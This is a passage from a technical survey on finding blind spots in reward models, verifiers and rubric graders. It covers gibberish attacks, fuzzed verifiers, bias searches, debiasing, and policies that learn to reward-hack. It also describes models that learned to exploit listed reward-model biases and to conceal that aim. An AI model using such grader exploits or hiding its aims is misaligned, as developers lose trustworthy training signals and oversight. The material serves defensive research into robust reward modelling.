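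This result required retraining the reward model from scratch. Fine-tuning the existing model on the new pairs alone lowered its accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

### When the policy and the reward model fail together

Exposure is high when a policy often writes the kind of bad answer that its reward model accepts. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for such cases in safety training. An attacker model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that looks legitimate, then writes one harmful and one safe answer to it. The reward model scores these two answers. The policy also answers the request, and an LLM judge rates how harmful the policy's answer is.

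Training will reinforce a harmful answer if the policy produces it and the reward model wrongly scores it highly. If the policy produces the answer but the reward model scores it correctly, training should correct the policy. If only the reward model is wrong, the policy is not yet producing the harmful answer.

The search exposed a failure of some kind in 63.5% of attempts against a small policy and its reward model. Liang and colleagues retrained the reward model before training the policy against it, because the policy would otherwise have kept learning from the old reward model's mistakes. The reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on a difficult set of requests that a model should refuse, but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

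A second search then found failures in only 4.3% of attempts, and many of those were ambiguous. This rate counts failures of either model, so it does not measure how much the reward model improved. Both searches also used the same catalogue of topics and tactics, so neither would have found a type of harm missing from it. The second search relied on an LLM judge, but three researchers who reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with nearly all of them.

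### Fuzzing verifiers

In software testing, fuzzing means running a program on many odd inputs to see what breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers. A program generates answers whose correctness is known in advance, then runs each one through two versions of a verifier, one buggy and one strict. An answer that only the buggy version accepts points to something that needs fixing.

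Ray wrote the bugs himself, imitating common mistakes such as treating the first number in an answer as the result. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong instructions to software tools and 56% of wrong computer programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none. Because Ray designed the answers to trigger the bugs, these figures do not show how common such bugs are in practice, but they do help to rank repairs. For example, requiring a clearly marked final answer alone reduced the mathematics figure from 83% to 23%.

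In 94 of 100 trials, a search using only the buggy verifier's verdicts took at most two attempts to find a wrong mathematics answer that the verifier accepted. A simple learning program, which chose answers from a fixed list, reached an average reward of 0.97 on mathematics while only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict verifier, its reward matched its accuracy. Ray did not train a language model, so it is unknown how quickly one would find these bugs.

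He also tested three existing open-source checkers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer, so whether this is a flaw depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. The third checker failed to read any of the 80 wrong tool instructions it received, so the fact that it rejected them all doesn't show that it can detect errors.

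### Gibberish that outscores real answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) converted everything an attacker wrote into a jumble of unrelated tokens before the reward model scored it. Meaningless text is bad by any standard, so no second judge was needed to confirm that the answers were bad. The attacker was trained by reinforcement learning to find the jumbles that scored best. An attack succeeded if its score was higher than that of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

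The main target was a leading Skywork-V2 reward model. Training increased the number of successful attacks from 9 of 800 (about 1%) to all 800. The average score rose from −18 to +44, compared with +17 for GPT-5's answers. Against a related reward model built on Qwen, the same method succeeded 93% of the time.

Random tokens scored only −3 on average and never beat GPT-5, so an auditor who tried nothing else would have found no problem. In another version of the attack, the full answers of up to 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30 points, but their first 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7, so a test on shorter answers would also have missed the flaw.

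### When a search finds nothing

Finding one clearly bad answer that scores highly proves that the reward model has a flaw, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that it has none. The 3/*n* bound for planted errors does not apply to an adversarial search, because the attempts are not a random sample of the answers a policy might write.

In the synthetic experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, two older attacks, which swapped synonyms or changed the style of the text, produced no clear failures. The reward model looked robust against those attacks, but Adv-RM, a stronger attack, produced a clear failure on every test prompt.

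Searching more widely helps, but even very wide coverage guarantees little. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) studied reward models that score each step of a solution. They edited correct solutions to mathematics problems to make the final answer wrong, and used a program to confirm that it was. An edit exposed a flaw if it raised the solution's score. They sorted the edits by type and size into 25 cells and kept the most damaging edit in each.

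They prove that the share of cells repaired puts no limit on the worst flaw remaining, as long as at least one cell is left. In a simulation with 576 cells, repairing 96% of them still left a flaw 62% as severe as the worst original one. A guarantee requires an assumption about how similar answers behave. If an edit's undeserved gain can change by at most *L* per unit of distance between edits, then

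worst remaining gain ≤ ε + *Lr*,

where ε is the largest gain among the edits already checked after repair and *r* is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest checked one. With rough values from their experiment, the limit was 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48 until they had checked all 25 cells. The worst flaw they had actually found was a gain of 0.294, so the limit was of no use. Natural language is also far more varied than a grid of 25 cells.

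Most of the discovered flaws arose because one reward model's overall score was the average of its step scores. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9 and a wrong conclusion that scores 0.1, for an average of 0.7. Adding four harmless checking steps that score 0.95 raises the average to 0.825, even though the conclusion is still wrong. If the overall score is the lowest step score instead, it stays at 0.1. In the main test, 44 edits raised the average and only one raised the minimum. On harder problems, 19 edits raised the minimum, but by much less.

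A faulty test can also make a reward model look robust. When Shihab and Afrin tried another reward model, their software could not read its scores and recorded only zeros, so they discarded the run.

### Shared flaws and unlikely answers

Adv-RM cannot find an answer that both reward models wrongly score highly, because the attacker's reward falls as the second model's score rises. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their synthetic experiments, they trained the two models on the same labels and varied only the order of the data, so both models would have learned any consistent mistake in those labels.

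Two reward models can share flaws. Every edit that fooled Shihab and Afrin's first reward model also fooled a second one, and 93% of those that fooled the second also fooled the first, although the second model's scores rose by tiny amounts. Their search could find these edits because a program checked the final answers. A search that relied on the second model to identify bad answers would not have flagged them.

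Bukharin and colleagues report that attacks on one of their three target models rarely worked on the others. This does not show that shared flaws are rare. When they attacked the largest model, for example, the search selected answers that the 70-billion-parameter model scored low, because that model supplied the second score.

Some answers that a search finds would also never come up in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' attacker wrote gibberish because nothing else could reach the reward model, and they applied no KL penalty. The gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26.3 points. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of writing it by exp(26.3/0.1), or about 10¹¹⁴. That may still not be enough over 2,048 tokens. If the starting policy has less than an 88% chance, on average, of continuing the pattern at each token, the ideal policy would still rarely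 write the gibberish. An ordinary policy would also have to produce some by accident before training could reinforce it.

Such an extreme example is still evidence that the reward model's scores are unreliable far from its training data. But it should rank lower on a blind-spot map than a milder flaw that the policy already exploits in one of every hundred answers.

### Whether retraining removes a flaw or moves it

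The repairs in the Adv-RM and *ARES* experiments largely held up when researchers repeated their searches. Shihab and Afrin retrained their reward model on half of the problems and attacked it on the other half. They found a flaw on 8 of 54 problems before the repair and on 2 to 4 afterward, depending on the run. The largest undeserved gain fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, so a substantial flaw remained.

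In each case the second search was the same kind as the first, so it could show only that the familiar flaws had become rarer. Shihab and Afrin used only one type of edit for the repair, and they do not know whether the repair helped against other types. Random edits worked as well for retraining as edits from their organized search.

Training a new policy against the repaired model is a harder test. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this with a reward model for clinical counseling trained on psychologists' preferences. Their list of flaws came from an actual training run, so they knew a policy could reach them. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when nothing discouraged it.

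They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the worse reply had at least one of the 20 bad habits on their list and the better reply had none. The retrained reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, up from 78.5%. When they trained a policy against it, the reward rose throughout training, but the policy's performance on a separate test of counseling conversations rose and then fell, as it had with the old reward model. A language model that searched the new run for bad habits listed mostly ones that were not among the original 20.

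This is the clearest evidence that retraining can replace one flaw with another, though it comes from one task and one round of retraining. The list of new habits also depends on what the language model detected, but the drop in scores on the separate test does not, so the policy was exploiting the retrained model in some way.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, can also remain exploitable after repair. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes an attacker that tried again after each repair and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Adding these rounds of attack and repair still raised the trained model's accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%.

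A flaw that looks new may also be a known flaw in a different form. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models exploited loopholes in simulated rules, including rules on drug patents and credit cards, and the simulation added a patch after each exploit. Many patches addressed only the wording of an exploit, and later answers often used the same mechanism while appearing to comply with the patch.

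These results are compatible if a reward model has many flaws, some harder for a policy to find than others. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step, and three kinds of bad answer earn undeserved rewards. The policy initially writes the first kind once in 100 answers, the second once in 1,000 and the third once in 10,000. The first appears in almost every step. If retraining removes it, the second still appears about every four steps, and if that is removed too, the third appears about every 40 steps. Each repair therefore delays the point at which the policy learns to exploit another flaw, which would explain why Bukharin and colleagues could train for longer.

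Baldo and colleagues propose continuing the search during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and can add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A second language model then checks every answer for the habits on the current list. Near the end of training, the policy's average score on the counseling test was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without the penalties, and the method also helped with the retrained reward model. But it can penalize only habits that have already appeared in the policy's answers.

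## Finding general biases that can be stated in words

An adversarial search returns individual answers, and the auditor has to work out what they have in common. In another kind of audit, the auditor looks for a general statement of a bias, such as "this reward model prefers answers with invented quotations." A developer can check that statement on new prompts and write training data to correct the bias.

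### The counterfactual test

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature is the obvious way to test for a preference, but it can mislead because answers that differ in one way usually differ in others too. If the gloomy answers in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will appear to penalize gloom too.

A counterfactual test compares two versions of the same answer. A language model rewrites an answer to add or remove one feature and leaves the rest alone, and the auditor records how the score changes. For a feature *A*, Wang and colleagues define the bias strength as

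*R*(*A*) = average of (score with *A* − score without *A*)

over many prompts and answers. If three answers score 4, 5 and 6 without the feature and 5.5, 6 and 6.5 with it, the bias strength is +1.

A reward model should prefer some features, such as accuracy, so a positive *R*(*A*) is not necessarily a flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a trusted judge. *J*(*A*) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. They call *A* a bias if *R*(*A*) > 0 and *J*(*A*) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model prefers the feature and the judge does not.

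Both numbers depend on the prompts. Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in the study, gave lists almost no advantage on a broad mixture of prompts (+0.02) but a large one in how-to guides (+2.30). The search therefore covers one topic at a time.

### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice, and had language models generate prompts for each. The search then goes through these steps:

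1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that set the high-scoring answers apart.
3. A rewriter adds each proposed feature to ordinary answers, and the program measures *R*(*A*) and *J*(*A*).
4. The program keeps the candidates that do best on the two measures.
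5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the program measures and selects again. After five rounds it has tried 320 candidates.
6. Three rewriters from different companies add the remaining features to answers on held-out prompts. A candidate must pass strict significance tests for both the reward model and the judge.

In the proposal step, Wang and colleagues reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model rated highest appear to be the worst, and ask a language model what the bad answers have in common. This steers the language model toward undesirable features. They don't mention reward-model biases, because the language model might then list biases described in its training data.

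Selection has to balance how much a candidate raises the reward against how rarely the judge prefers it. Suppose candidate X raises the reward by 2 points and the judge prefers it in 30% of pairs, while Y raises the reward by 1 point and the judge prefers it in 5%. Each is better on one measure, so both are worth keeping. A candidate that raises the reward by 0.8 points and that the judge prefers in 35% of pairs is worse than X on both measures, so it is the first one to discard.

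Varying the candidates can lead the search far from where it started. One sampled answer about politics had a typo in it, which led to the candidate "contains minor spelling or typographical errors." The reward model gave such errors lower scores, but the candidate passed the first round of selection. Successive variations on it produced repeated words, then extra spacing between words, and finally triple spaces, which the reward model scored higher. Five rounds of search also did better than one large round with the same number of candidates, although Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

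### What the search found

After a last check by hand, Wang and colleagues had 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a fresh set of prompts, 10 of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge. Some of the others were harmless. For example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that ended with "Hope this helps!", but the judge had no preference.

The table lists five of the ten confirmed biases, with ranges across the three rewriters. The last column is the share of the originally sampled answers that had the feature.

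| Feature | Topic | Gain in reward | Judge prefers it | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.0 to 1.3 | 2% | 0% |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | 1.1 to 1.3 | 8–18% | 1.6% |
| Claim to learn continuously from conversations | The model's consciousness | 0.6 to 1.0 | 11–12% | 10.2% |
| Explanations of terms in parentheses | The model's consciousness | 1.5 to 2.2 | 26–39% | 5.5% |
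| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.5 to 3.2 | 17–26% | 6.0% |

A gap of *d* points between Skywork-V2-8B's scores for two answers corresponds to a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. For a gap of 1.2 points, the predicted probability that people will choose the triple-spaced version is 77%.

The preference for triple spacing varied widely by topic. Triple spacing raised the score by 2.4 points on average when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, and lowered it by 3.7 points when they wanted a workplace email. The average effect over all 20 topics was less than 0.1 points, so a test that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

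The bias toward quotations is more worrying. When a user asked whether a video game update had secretly enabled a feature, the model originally answered that it couldn't verify this. The rewriter added a denial and attributed it to the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected a wider problem and tested a feature they wrote themselves: specific invented details about a made-up event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 16% of pairs. A bias found by the search may therefore be one case of a broader flaw.

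### What the search can miss

Nobody knows how many biases Skywork-V2-8B has, so we can't tell from these results what share the search found. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues added known biases. They chose three features that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used one reward model as both the biased model and the judge, giving answers with the feature a bonus in the biased model's score and an equal penalty in the judge's. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them, then checked whether the proposal step named the right feature.

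Noise made surprisingly little difference. The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that its proposals were partly guesses based on the text, not just inferences from the scores.

How often the feature appeared in the sampled answers mattered much more. The proposal step worked best when some answers had the feature and others didn't. When none or all of the answers had it, the language model had no contrast to explain. Each setting had only ten runs, so the success rates are rough.

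Variation can still introduce a feature missing from the samples, as it did with triple spacing, but that depended on a lucky typo. Wang and colleagues think they probably didn't miss any obvious, widespread bias, but the 13 topics without a finding may still contain rarer ones. Sampling from the policy about to be trained would at least cover the features its outputs already have.

### Old biases in newer reward models

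Biases toward length, confidence and agreement with the user have been known for years. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models still had them. Four were recent, including Skywork-V2-8B, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa.

One test for length bias used grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct answer of about 180 words each. A second version of the test replaced the correct answer with a padded one of about 480 words. The older model couldn't tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it usually chose the padded answer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

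To test for a bias toward confidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Adding this hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Every model also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, so training could teach a policy to sound sure when it is wrong.

The sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model got right by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork-V2-8B did so in 31% of cases.

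Fein and colleagues then tried a simple correction that requires no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, *h*, and calculates the score from it. They averaged the vectors of verbose answers and of concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that represents verbosity. The corrected vector is

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*,

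which removes whatever part of *h* lies along *p*.

The correction reduced the length and hedging biases. It also reduced some models' bias toward answers in certain positions, such as the last option in a list. Applying all three corrections at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the benefit in use was small. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, correcting for length raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

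Fein and colleagues couldn't use the simple correction to reduce sycophancy, because making the models agree less with mistaken users also made them agree less with users who were right. They also found that the models slightly favored or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. They class both biases as too complex for this correction.

### Automating the repair and the explanation

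Two systems from September 2026 extend this work. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature, it computes how to adjust the final weights that turn *h* into a score. Given a new dataset, it estimates which features affect the scores most and applies only the adjustments for those features. It needs the answers and their scores, but no human labels.

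Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain came on a test of comparisons where style conflicts with people's preferences. Accuracy there rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still no better than guessing.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two answers and explain in words why one scored higher, instead of using a fixed list. A rewriter then adds the supposed reason to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the explanation passes, and training makes similar explanations more likely.

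In the best case, 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both checks, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, although clumsy rewrites could have caused some of the failures. Auditors who read a few high-scoring answers and guess what the reward model liked will probably be wrong often.

From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases in a reward model based on Mistral 7B. For example, it scored answers higher if they repeated the user's details or attached a precise confidence range to a rough estimate. Retraining the model with examples that countered these biases raised its accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining it with the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

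### When a rewrite changes too much

All these methods assume that a rewrite changes only the intended feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues tested this assumption on film reviews in *RATE* (2024). They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos.

One misspelled review that started with a vowel scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Rewriting twice cancels accidental changes as long as the rewriter makes the same kinds of change in both directions and those changes affect the score equally in both versions.

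On real reward models, comparing long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of length bias than double rewriting did. Part of the reported preference for length may therefore have come from other differences between long and short answers.

Wang and colleagues mostly compared an original answer with a single rewrite, and relied on three different rewriters to expose accidental changes. The rewriters sometimes disagreed. For example, long bullet points in lists of ideas for TikTok videos raised the reward by 6.4 points with one rewriter and by 0.3 with another, and this candidate bias failed the final test.

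To confirm a bias, Wang and colleagues required significant results from at least two of the three rewriters, but they applied this rule to the reward model and the judge separately. Two of the ten confirmed biases are less certain than the rest because only one rewriter's edits both raised the reward and made the judge favor the response less. These two biases are toward encouraging believers in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence and toward describing mistakes that get wrongdoers caught.

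### When the judge has the same bias

Like Adv-RM, the search by Wang and colleagues cannot find a flaw that the judge, its second reviewer, shares. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models and LLM judges with people. They used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

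People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while three LLM judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. With a judge like that, *J*(*A*) would be well above 0.5, and the search would treat sycophancy as a legitimate preference and discard it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may favor sycophantic answers less, but Wang and colleagues did not compare its judgments with people's. They manually removed candidates that seemed harmless, but this could not restore biases that the judge had already rejected.

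Human judgments can also show that an apparent bias in a reward model is a preference people share. The reward models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too. Jargon and vagueness were real problems, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.

The bias toward jargon may have started as a slight tendency in the training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, the original raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. After retraining, the rate at which the models disagreed with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models already chose sycophantic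 answers less often than people did, so the retraining moved them further from human judgment.

### Whether a policy would learn the bias

Wang and colleagues caution that some of the biases they found may appear too rarely in a policy's answers for the policy to learn them. Triple spacing is the clearest example. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a gain of 1.2 points would multiply the odds of a triple-spaced answer by e¹², or about 163,000. If the starting policy wrote one such answer in a billion, the ideal policy would still triple-space fewer than one answer in 5,000.

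Explanations in parentheses are a more immediate concern, even though the judge's preference against them was much weaker, because they raised the reward more and already appeared in 5.5% of the sampled answers on their topic. Those samples came from six other models, so a developer would need to repeat the count with their own policy.

A policy can pick up common biases from the reward model it is trained against. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, against a reward model and, separately, against their corrected version of it, then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. Unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74 with the original reward model, but only to 0.58 with the corrected one. Answer quality was slightly higher with the corrected one.

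### Who should see the map

A list of biases in plain words is easy for a developer to use, but a language model can read it too. Anthropic researchers Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied what may happen if it does. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong.

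They then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left out all examples involving five of them. The model also came to exploit those five more often, although it had only read about them. After further training to conceal its aim, the model almost never admitted that aim under automated questioning.

Reading about the biases was only part of the cause, because the second stage rewarded the model for exploiting them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested the effect of reading alone. They trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The rate of reward hacking in their largest model rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents saying that Claude never does this lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic further training removed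 much of the effect. The documents totaled about 150 million tokens, far more text than a blind-spot map.

Listing a reward model's biases could make the rarely triggered ones easier to exploit. An ordinary policy is unlikely to stumble on triple spacing, but one that has read about it and learned to seek reward could try it on purpose. The people who repair the reward model need the full list, but developers have good reason to keep it out of the policy's prompts and training data. They also have good reason to fix the listed flaws before publishing them, since public text often ends up in the training data of later models.

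## Whether a grader's test scores predict how it holds up in training

Developers usually choose a grader by its score on a fixed set of answers. This works only if training against higher-scoring graders also produces better policies. Several groups have checked this by training policies against graders with known test scores.

### A better-scoring verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues tested their mathematics verifiers on 8,000 answers, using GPT-4o to judge whether each matched the answer key. GPT-4o agreed closely with two people on a sample of 1,000 answers (kappa 0.93). The rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but how often they rejected correct ones varied widely. The three verifiers rejected between 12% and 22% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and between 42% and 65% on general science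 questions.

One of these verifiers also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are often too complicated for the rules to recognize. An error rate measured on the starting policy may therefore underestimate the rate on the better policy that training produces.

Huang and colleagues had a small language model re-examine the answers that the rules rejected. They tried the model both before and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. They also tried general-verifier, a grader another group had trained. The table gives each grader's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) on the answers the rules rejected. The last three columns show how policies trained with each grader scored on two sets of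 mathematics problems and one set of science questions.

| Second grader | Precision | Recall | Mathematics, DeepScaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Small model, as it was | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

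Fine-tuning improved both of the small model's test scores but made it a worse grader for training. On science questions, the policy trained with this grader ended up slightly below the 36.4 it had scored before training.

The mathematics scores come from the best point in each run, so they don't show the collapse that followed. The reward hacking described earlier began after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR. The fine-tuned grader's reward diverged from GPT-4o's after 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and after 200 on the science questions. A developer who tried the grader for 300 steps on DeepScaleR would not have seen the hacking.

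### Testing verifiers with nonsense

Huang and colleagues then tested whether a direct attack would have exposed the weak grader. They wrote 13 kinds of worthless answer to each of 471 problems, including single symbols, gibberish, and confident openings such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". They counted how often each grader accepted them.

The fine-tuned grader accepted 35% of the confident openings, 30% of the single symbols and 11% of the gibberish. The original small model accepted 22%, 24% and 21%, so both graders clearly failed. The policy never exploited the original model, but it did use gibberish against the fine-tuned one, even though fine-tuning had roughly halved the acceptance rate for gibberish. The attack therefore showed that both graders were vulnerable but did not predict which one the policy would exploit.

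A weak policy may not fully explain the difference between the graders, though Huang and colleagues suggest it as the reason. The same kind of policy found a single symbol that worked on the fine-tuned grader, even though that grader was only slightly more likely than the other to accept single symbols. With one run per grader, the difference could also be due to chance. The next section describes a later rerun with both graders.

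Passing the attack may be a better predictor of how a grader holds up in training than failing it. The grader xVerify-3B accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of nonsense answer. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

xVerify is a discriminative verifier, meaning that it gives its verdict directly. The graders that failed were generative and wrote out their reasoning first, which gives a misleading answer more chances to steer them. This could explain the difference, but xVerify-3B is also twice the size of the small model and had different training data. Size alone did not guarantee safety. One 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics accepted 12% of the worthless answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

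Another reason not to treat this as a test of prediction is that Huang and colleagues chose the single symbols and gibberish after seeing the policy use them.

Results from other studies are also mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. So a test can separate bad graders from good ones when the difference is large. But Gupta and Joshi also cite a grader that resisted an automated attack before training and was still exploited, and a verifier whose much higher accuracy improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

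### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks rank reward models by how often they prefer the better answer. The first widely used one, RewardBench, became a poor guide as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used in training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for the original RewardBench. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them already.

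Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with how well the models worked in use. The scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling but only partly predicted results from PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. This makes sense because best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes, while reinforcement learning moves the policy toward answers that no fixed benchmark contains.

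Policies could also do much worse after training when the reward model came from a different family of language models from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against simply picking the top-ranked reward model. At the time, that was Skywork-V2-8B, which rewards triple spacing in political opinions.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy counts only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. Training also needs the scores to differ clearly among the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, which for two answers *y* and *y*′ drawn from the policy is

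Var(*r*) = ½ × average of (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))².

They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of answer equally often, one better than the other. Reward model X scores them 0.50 and 0.52, while reward model Y scores them 0.2 and 0.8. X ranks all possible answers correctly, while Y makes many mistakes on answers that the policy hardly ever writes. But X's reward variance is only 0.0001, compared with 0.09 for Y, so the minimum training time is almost ten times as long with X. Rescaling X would not help if both models already use the full range of scores for other answers.

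The theorem is about a simpler algorithm than GRPO. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, which should offset part of the effect. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some experiments, training on a high-variance proxy produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that can only tell beginners' mistakes from competent work gives nearly the same score to everything a strong policy produces. A ranking that ignores the policy therefore can't identify the best reward model for every use.

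However, a grader with high score variance can still be unsafe to train against. A blind spot can raise the variance by giving some bad answers much higher scores than the rest, and a policy may then quickly learn to produce those bad answers.

### Rubrics and the graders that apply them

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers increasingly write a rubric for each prompt, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the model marks as met.

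In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the gold reward. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often each grader credited criteria that most of the panel rejected.

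During training, they looked only at criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
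| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Here the test before training ranked all four cases correctly but did not show how large the problem would become. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten on the starting policy's answers, but by the end of training nearly two thirds of its new credits were wrong.

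The damage was visible on HealthBench, a separate medical test. With the weak grader, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of training.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions throughout training. The most common was crediting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. A map of these blind spots could have listed the right kinds of error while badly underestimating their frequency. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted into categories, and the way it described the mistakes may have made them look more alike than they were.

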